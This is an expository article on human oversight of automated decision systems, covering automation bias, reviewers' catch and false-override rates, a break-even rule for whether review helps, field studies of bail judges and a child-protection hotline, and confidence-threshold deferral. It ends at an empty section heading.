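# Human oversight and deployment design of automated decision systems

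## Terms, roles and known human errors under automation

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change how it runs or how its outputs are used. Organisations use such systems to decide who receives a benefit or a loan and to suggest medical diagnoses, and a growing body of law calls for human oversight of them. Lawmakers hope that the person overseeing a system will notice and correct its mistakes. The accuracy of a system differs from the quality of the decisions people make with it, and a process that uses an accurate system can still produce bad decisions.

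Suppose a benefit office decides 10,000 claims a month using software that gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 wrong outputs. Caseworkers review every output before it takes effect. Their catch rate is the share of the system's errors that they correct, and their false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. If they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, 200 errors remain and the caseworkers add 95, for a total of 295 wrong decisions. If they instead catch 20% and wrongly change 2%, the total is 590, more than the software would have produced alone. Joint performance is the accuracy or harm rate of the final decisions that person and system produce together, and it differs between the two cases even though the software is the same. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues found in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human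 Oversight* (2024) that the research is mixed on whether people improve joint performance.

### When a recommendation is a decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case or recommends one to a person. The software can be rule-based or learned from data, so it does not have to use artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also counts rule-based systems as automated decision systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

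Including recommendations is more contentious, because a deployer may argue that its decisions are not automated if a member of staff signs each one. The EDPS lists this among the common false assumptions about oversight. Before a recommendation appears, the software has already determined which data matter and drawn inferences from them. If the member of staff then accepts the result mainly because the system produced it, the outcome is the same as it would have been without her. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

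The EDPS advises deployers to presume that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to oversee the system as if it ran alone. It does not claim that every system that recommends also decides. Frequent agreement with a system is weak evidence of deference. If the benefit office's software is right 95% of the time, an excellent caseworker will also agree with it about 95% of the time. Her decisions in the 500 cases where she should disagree are better evidence of whether she defers to the software.

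### Where the person stands

People can have quite different roles around the same system. A reviewer checks individual outputs and can change them. Some reviewers approve every output, such as a radiologist who reads and corrects each AI-generated report before it goes to the ward. Others handle selected cases. In a benefit office, for example, the software might decide most claims and pass a caseworker only those in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a rule for handing cases to a person is called a deferral. An operator, such as a pilot with the autopilot engaged, supervises a machine while it runs and may have to take control. A hospital's safety officer who studies a diagnostic tool's results over several weeks, looking for a slow loss of accuracy, audits the system in aggregate. An override occurs when a reviewer or an operator replaces the system's output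 with their own decision.

These positions expose different errors. A caseworker who takes claims one at a time cannot see that the office refuses one group more often than another, because the pattern exists only across many claims. The auditor can see it, but too late for the people the office has already refused. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore argue for several layers of oversight at once. One layer corrects single outputs in real time, another monitors the system over longer periods and can have it retrained or redesigned, and a compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. They also insist that oversight is deliberate, which means somebody has to assign the tasks to named people and train them.

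How much these people still do depends on which parts of the work the software has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can be fully manual, fully automatic or anywhere in between. In the benefit office, the software may fetch payroll records, estimate the household's income, propose a refusal and send the letter. If a manager gives only the choice between refusal and payment back to the caseworker, the software still gathers and analyses the information, and the caseworker decides using facts she did not collect.

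The model is also relevant to the gap between accuracy and outcome, because its main criterion for evaluating a design is how the automation affects human performance, and the automation's reliability is secondary. Some evidence suggests that the stage being automated matters. Drawing on a review of the research, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that people over-rely on an aid more when it recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis.

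### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper, the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined why the person who remains after automation so often does badly. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, the easy parts of the job are gone, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in what remains.

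Meanwhile the operator loses practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has long only watched the automatic controls may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

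Between emergencies, the operator monitors the system. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible. Even a fully attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two differ.

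Only some of this carries over to office decisions. The loss of practice plausibly does, because a caseworker who sees only finished recommendations stops working out entitlements herself. The problem of attention plausibly does too, when 19 outputs in 20 are correct. The argument about real-time checking is weaker in an office, because a claim can usually wait an hour and a caseworker can telephone an employer to learn something the system never had. Even in the control room, Bainbridge allowed for a solution in which the computer decides by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Real-time checking is therefore impossible only under a particular, though common, arrangement of the work.

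### Errors of omission and commission

Bainbridge argued mostly from other people's studies and from what was known about industrial plants. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick directly tested one part of the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described their study as the first to compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

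Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half of the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters set the aid to miss six events and give a wrong instruction at six others. They told the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

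An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid has not flagged it. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction, either without checking it against other evidence or despite that evidence. The students with the aid made this error on an average of 3.92 of six occasions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

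The aid still improved the total score. Out of every 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and students without it to about 84. The gain came from the 88 events where the aid was right, of which aided students got 83 correct and unaided students 72. On the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students got fewer than 6 correct and unaided students nearly 12. An evaluator who saw only the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would miss that the remaining mistakes were concentrated in the events where it failed. Those are the events an organisation has in mind when it puts a person in the loop.

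Both kinds of error are commonly called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence. The students made these errors even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 people who answered a questionnaire afterwards, so it cannot establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

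In some comparable tests, professionals have done no better than these students, who were earning course credit, had nothing at stake and had a joystick to distract them. Aviation Today reported that virtually all the pilots in one flight simulation shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The bias also occurs in medical tasks where people have only one thing to do, such as looking for cancer in scans, so the joystick doesn't fully explain it.

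### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

A student who pressed the wrong button may not have looked at the gauge, or may have read it and believed the aid instead, and a count of wrong responses does not distinguish the two cases. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. In strong automation bias, people know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They treat weak bias as negligence and strong bias as deference, in which the person gives the system an authority that its record does not justify. They mention the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification although they had noticed that some of its displays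 were wrong, which is close to strong automation bias.

The two forms are harder to separate in practice. Bainbridge's operators, who copied numbers into a log without noticing them, had looked at the evidence but not taken it in. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Displaying evidence more prominently may help a caseworker who does not look at it, but will do little for one who has read the payslip and assumes that the software must know better. Both forms also presuppose that the person could have found and used the contrary evidence. If a manager allows thirty seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, the resulting errors are not automation bias on this account, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

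Several related terms describe how people's reliance on a system changes over time. Complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right, and Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias closely resembles it. Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after many that needed no action. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Researchers have documented it especially among people who have seen an algorithm err, even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement overall. In the benefit office, automation bias and complacency lower the catch rate, and aversion raises the false override rate. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

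Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for the process.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues approach these failures from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows of the danger and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to. They derive four conditions from these requirements.

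A person overseeing a system has the power to intervene, also called causal power, if their actions can change the system or its effects. They lack this power if the stop button doesn't work or if nobody acts on their objections. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it, according to the EDPS.

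An overseer has "epistemic access" when they know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. This knowledge only has to be good enough for the task. A caseworker, for example, would need to see the payroll record as well as the proposed refusal, and to know roughly which kinds of claim the software handles badly.

Agency to act, also called self-control, means that a person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job itself prevents them from meeting this condition. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a limit on self-control, since it applies even to people who are capable and willing.

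On one account, power, access and agency together suffice for moral responsibility, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employer who takes away a reviewer's power to intervene therefore also takes away much of the ground for blaming her. People also seem to feel less responsible when they lack a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without one in a drone-crash experiment felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding concerns how responsible people feel and does not show that having a meaningful choice would have helped them prevent more crashes.

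The remaining condition is fitting intentions. A caseworker whose bonus depends on how many files she closes may have the power, information and concentration to correct an error and still let it pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out people with conflicting interests, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

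The four conditions are a conceptual analysis and cannot be refuted as worded, because whenever a willing reviewer misses an error, one can reply that her access or self-control was insufficient. They are more useful for identifying what an oversight role lacks than for predicting how many errors the person in it will catch. How much of each condition is enough also depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot working beside a person might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

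## Deciding whether a reviewer will improve the outcome

A caseworker who reviews a benefit office's automated decisions can increase the number of wrong ones, even if she has the authority, knowledge, attention and motivation to correct errors, because she also changes some decisions that were right. Before adding her to the process, the office needs to know which errors it wants her to catch, what information she has that the software lacks, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

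A check that finds one kind of error can be useless against another. Suppose the software sometimes misreads the income on a payslip and sometimes applies last year's income limit. A caseworker who compares the payslip with the extracted figure will find the misreading. However long she spends on the file, she will find the outdated limit only if she knows the current one.

To improve on an automated system's decisions, a reviewer usually needs information the system never received, such as what a claimant said by telephone or a letter that nobody scanned. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail judges, calls this private information. It matters because experts have done worse than statistical models on prediction tasks in decades of research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova,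 2020). If an office cannot name any private information that its caseworkers hold, it has little reason to expect them to improve the outcome.

A reviewer may correct one kind of mistake and introduce another, and the two may not be equally harmful. A wrong refusal can leave a family without rent money, whereas the office may be able to recover a wrong payment.

### The break-even rule

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. Without review, the share of wrong final decisions is e. With review, it is the errors she leaves in place plus the ones she introduces:

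e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is smaller than e only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of all cases in which she turns a wrong output into a right decision, and the right side is the share in which she turns a right output into a wrong decision.

The benefit office's software processes 10,000 files a month and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Suppose caseworkers review every file, catch 60% of the errors, and wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs. They correct 300 errors but introduce 285 new ones, so the office ends the month with 485 wrong decisions, 15 fewer than without review. At ten minutes a file, the review takes almost 1,700 hours, or about 110 hours for each wrong decision avoided.

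Now the provider improves the software, and its error rate falls to 2%. The same caseworkers correct 120 of the 200 errors and leave 80. They also wrongly change 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs, for a total of 374 errors. The office makes fewer mistakes than before the upgrade, but it would have made only 200 by accepting every output. Even if the caseworkers caught every software error, they would still add 294 of their own.

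| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | Highest f at which a 60% catch rate still reduces errors | Highest f that a perfect catch rate could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

For a yes-or-no decision, the rule means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. With the older software, 300 of the caseworkers' 585 overrides were right (51%), and with the improved software only 120 of 414 were (29%). This form of the rule is easier to use because an office only needs to have a sample of overrides re-examined and doesn't need to know e, c or f.

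A reviewer can improve the outcome without being more accurate than the system overall. A caseworker who ignores the software and decides every claim afresh might be right 90% of the time. If her mistakes fall evenly across claims, she corrects 90% of the software's errors (her catch rate) but also overturns 10% of its correct decisions (her false override rate). Because the software is 95% accurate, she would double the number of errors from 500 to 1,000. The same caseworker could improve on the software by overriding it only when she has a document that contradicts it.

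So far every mistake has counted the same. Let A be the harm avoided by correcting one of the system's errors, B the harm done by spoiling a correct output, and k the cost of reviewing one case, including the harm from the delay. Review is then worth having only if

e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B + k

Suppose the office counts a wrong payment as one unit of harm and a wrong refusal as five. If the improved software's 200 errors are all wrong refusals, and the caseworkers' 294 false overrides all pay claims that the office should have refused, the caseworkers prevent 600 units of harm by correcting 120 refusals and add 294. Review reduces harm even though it nearly doubles the number of errors. If instead the older software's errors are all wrong payments and the caseworkers' false overrides are all wrong refusals, the caseworkers prevent 300 units of harm by stopping 300 payments and add 1,425 by refusing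 285 valid claims. Review then removes 15 errors but adds 1,125 units of harm overall. In a real office, the software and the caseworkers each make both kinds of mistake, so the office has to count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

### Why the rates change with the system

The calculation for the improved software kept the caseworkers' catch rate at 60% and their false override rate at 3%. This probably overstates how well they would perform, because both rates depend partly on the system they review.

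A reviewer may check less when the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either examine a job application, which takes effort, or rely on an AI's signal. She examines it only if the signal leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. A more accurate AI leaves doubt less often, so she examines fewer applications and lets through a larger share of the AI's remaining errors. In the model, combined accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter examines everything, and when the AI is perfect, but lower in between. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that examining an application always gives the right answer.

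He tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate their AI was.

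The recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on an application, and those with the 85% AI about 19. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds, so the better AI hardly reduced the time spent. The worse AI made recruiters look longer, but they did not open significantly more sections of each application. The two groups with AI were about equally accurate in deciding whether to interview (75.4% and 74.4%, a gap that chance could easily produce). The group with the worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that also took account of confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

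Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed to a more important comparison, between the recruiters and the AI working alone. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, more than ten points above the recruiters who used it. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI were only about 85% accurate, and since almost every override in that group was a mistake, this implies a false override rate of roughly 15%. Collins also doubted that the difference between the 75% and 85% groups would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two AIs differed in several words of praise as well as in the stated accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence that good systems make reviewers lazy, but better evidence that people override good systems too much.

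Better systems also make errors rarer, and people miss a larger share of the things they rarely encounter. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for targets. The effect may be weaker or stronger in caseworkers reading benefit claims, but even a moderate one could matter. At an error rate of 2%, caseworkers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs reduce the office's total from 200 errors to 178 per 10,000 cases. If rarity lowers their catch rate to 40%, the total rises to 218, so their review adds errors even though they wrongly change no more correct outputs than before.

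Rarity also makes test results hard to apply to real work, because researchers often use test sets with far more targets than reviewers see at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, deliberately used one cancer for every healthy case to study how breast radiologists respond to high prevalence and to AI support. Radiologists might catch a much smaller share of cancers in a screening clinic, where almost every woman is healthy, than in a test like that.

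An office also cannot infer the catch rate from how well its reviewers do when the system is right. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. A hospital that saw its radiologists rate about 80% of cases correctly when the system was right, and assumed they would catch about 80% of its errors, would have overestimated the catch rate by a factor of roughly two to four.

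The AI in that experiment was simulated, and a real system that errs in 30% of cases would be unusual. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar effect in inexperienced readers but not in very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 in both conditions. With nine readers and 20 cases, the study is too small to show that experience protects completely, but both experiments suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on who does the reviewing.

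Advice can change a reviewer's decisions even when she does not trust it too much. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) examined an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others, even though users reported distrusting it. They suggest several explanations. One is that a more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks, which take time to dismiss, so a reader who is short of time may not finish searching the image and may miss a cancer even though the tool advised her correctly. Telling her to trust the software less would not give her more time. Another is that a reader may see a borderline feature that she would normally have followed up, wait for the software to mark it, and dismiss it when no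 mark appears.

A recommendation can also change the consequences a decision-maker faces for a choice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. She considers this consistent with the recommendations having changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if the recommendation was against it than if the recommendation supported it.

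Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill that made them useful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses the most prominent field evidence, which comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. For now, the decline is a reason to keep measuring the catch rate after launch, but it can't be used to predict how fast that rate will drop.

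### What the averages can tell a deployer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

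The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one research team's experiments, participants who classified pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. With the same design, participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they reached 69%.

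The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so only the people's catch rate and false override rate can explain why one combination gained 17 points and the other lost 4. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The bird task shows that a combination can be more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is how most offices arrange review.

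Margondai and colleagues note that most of these experiments predate the strongest language models, and many used simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. The October 2026 edition pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have missed studies or misread statistics, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Still, the results closely match the 2024 result, so the losses were probably not peculiar to older systems.

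The two figures apply to different decisions. If caseworkers decide claims today and the office is considering giving them an AI tool, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and on average people do better with AI. If the software already decides claims and the office is considering adding reviewers, it should compare the combination with the software alone. The better-of-the-two figure makes that comparison only where the software outperforms the people. The 2026 figure also rests on just 171 results, because most of the studies never measured the AI alone. A provider's report that staff work better with its product may be true, but it doesn't show that staff using the product do better than the product alone.

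An office cannot use either average to predict its own results. When combinations were compared with the better partner, sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in results in the 2024 analysis and about 6% in the 2026 analysis. The rest reflects real differences between tasks, people and systems, such as those between the birds and the hotel reviews. The averages also pool speed, accuracy and creative quality, and they do not account for the harm of a wrong refusal. Most importantly, they do not provide the office's own c and f, so an office whose caseworkers can telephone employers cannot use them to work out how much those calls help.

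A deployer whose software outperforms its staff should expect universal review to make decisions worse, unless it has specific evidence otherwise. Such evidence could be that reviewers have information the software lacks, or that people and AI handle different parts of the task, with nobody redoing all of it. This division of labour was associated with better results in the 2026 analysis, but the researchers describe the finding as exploratory because the experiments that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

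### Overrides by judges and call workers

Studies of real decisions come closer to what a deployer needs, but they often lack a known right answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, for example, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court. An official can, however, establish whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit.

Angelova and colleagues found a way around this in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. By law, judges there must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant fails to appear or is arrested again. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They could not calculate this from the judge's own records, because she had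 detained some of those people. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants, so the researchers could extrapolate from their cases. Holding the release rate constant prevents a judge from appearing more skilled just because she is stricter.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done no worse by overriding at random.

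Good and bad judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so an administrator who monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

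The result was more encouraging at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home. A software fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

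The call workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After its introduction, they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those for which that score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real risks.

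The hotline workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports for which the tool all but required an investigation, and 57% of those it had flagged this way by mistake. For most other scores, there was no clear difference in how often they investigated overestimated and correctly scored reports. The workers were therefore good at catching scores that were too low but mediocre at catching scores that were too high, and whether their review was worth having depends on how one weighs missing a child at risk against investigating a family needlessly. These comparisons are also limited because the corrected score used to identify errors was itself only a prediction of risk.

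De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers resisted the wrong scores, but they offer plausible reasons. The workers heard the call, which was not available to the tool. They could also look up the same administrative records, which still showed the true figure where the fault had turned a family's history into a zero. And they had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unknown whether staff who start after its introduction would do as well.

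Participants in an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had none of these advantages. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises the study, in which 292 students in Zurich used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could take an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. Being allowed to adjust it raised that figure by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

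The participants were students with a short profile and no experience of the task, so the result is weak evidence about trained staff with access to a full file. Together with the two field studies, though, it suggests that reviewers can rarely make good overrides without information the algorithm lacks. Having such information is not sufficient, since most of the bail judges had it and made worse decisions with it.

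### Choosing an arrangement

An office can do without automation, let the software advise caseworkers, send only some cases to review, or automate fully and audit the results. The law may rule out some of these options. The choice among the rest depends on whether the software or the person is more accurate, which of them has information the other lacks, and how quickly someone could find and fix a mistake.

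Having people decide without software makes sense if they outperform it and its advice would mislead them more often than it helped. It is also the prudent choice when nobody can establish how often the software is wrong, because the office could not then tell whether the software or its reviewers were helping.

An advisory system suits work in which staff generally judge better than the software and have relevant information in most cases, as the participants in the bird experiment and, in some respects, the hotline workers did. The caseworker decides, and the software does what it is good at, such as searching hundreds of administrative records. Letting reluctant staff depart from the advice may also persuade them to use it. Sele and Chugunova's result suggests that this is not enough reason on its own, because a modest rise in use may not make up for the harm from bad adjustments. An office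 can limit this harm by checking whose overrides turn out to be right. Angelova and colleagues conclude from the variation among judges that no single oversight policy suits everyone, and raise the possibility of learning from the most skilled and constraining the least skilled.

If the software is generally better than the staff, reviewing every claim tends to fail the break-even rule, but reviewing only a group of claims in which errors are concentrated may still pass it. The caseworkers who made outcomes worse when 2% of outputs were wrong would, at 12%, correct about seven errors in every hundred claims and introduce fewer than three. Selective review can therefore improve outcomes if the office can identify such claims beforehand.

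Full automation with an audit makes the most sense when reviewers have no private information and most of their overrides are wrong. Based on the bail judges' figures, automating release decisions would have reduced misconduct, but it would have lost the contribution of the best tenth of judges. In the benefit office, full automation would mean 200 wrong decisions a month with the improved software, compared with 374 under universal review. The people affected would need a way to get those decisions corrected, so full automation is much easier to defend where an appeal can undo the harm than where the harm is permanent.

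One argument for keeping reviewers anyway is that a system's error rate can jump suddenly, as the fault in Allegheny County suggests. If a bad data feed raised the benefit software's error rate from 2% to 10% for a month, caseworkers with a 60% catch rate and a 3% false override rate would reduce that month's errors by 330, from 1,000 to 670. In a normal month the same caseworkers add 174 errors. Assuming all errors are equally harmful, reviewing every claim prevents more harm than it causes only if such a fault affects more than about one month in three. A weekly audit that re-decides a random sample of claims could detect the jump without adding errors in the other months, but by then the office would already have sent out a week's worth of faulty decisions.

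## Choosing which cases a person should see

A benefit office that wants caseworkers to review only the claims its software is most likely to get wrong must pick those claims before anyone has opened the file. Most methods start from a confidence score, the software's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The office sends claims that score below a cutoff to a caseworker and lets the software decide the rest. Where to set the cutoff depends on how much harm a mistake does, how often caseworkers make mistakes, and what their time costs.

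### Deferral by threshold

Let p be the probability that the software's output on a particular claim is wrong, and h the probability that the final decision will be wrong if a caseworker handles the claim. Let L be the harm of a wrong decision and k the cost of the review. The office should defer the claim if

p·L > h·L + k

The left side is the expected loss from letting the software decide, and the right side is the expected loss from involving a person. This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that recognise printed characters. Chow assigned a single fixed loss to refusing to decide, which corresponds to the whole right side here.

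Suppose a wrong decision does €500 of harm on average, a review costs €10, and caseworkers get 4% of the claims they handle wrong. The expected cost of sending a claim to a caseworker is then €30 (€10 for the review plus 4% of €500), so the office should send any claim on which the software has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. For a small supplementary payment, where a mistake does only €100 of harm, the expected cost is €14 and the threshold rises to 14%. Using one threshold for everything would send caseworkers too many small claims or too few large ones. For the same reason, if wrong refusals do more harm than wrong payments, the threshold should be lower for proposed refusals.

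The rule's weakness is that it uses the same h for every claim. Suppose the software is right on 70% of claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes, and caseworkers, who see the same incomplete accounts, are right on 65%. On claims with a missing payslip, the software is right on 85%, and caseworkers, who can telephone the employer, are right on 97%. A threshold on the software's confidence selects the self-employed claims first, although caseworkers do worse than the software on those. Caseworkers may then run out of time before they reach the claims with missing payslips.

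### Learning to defer

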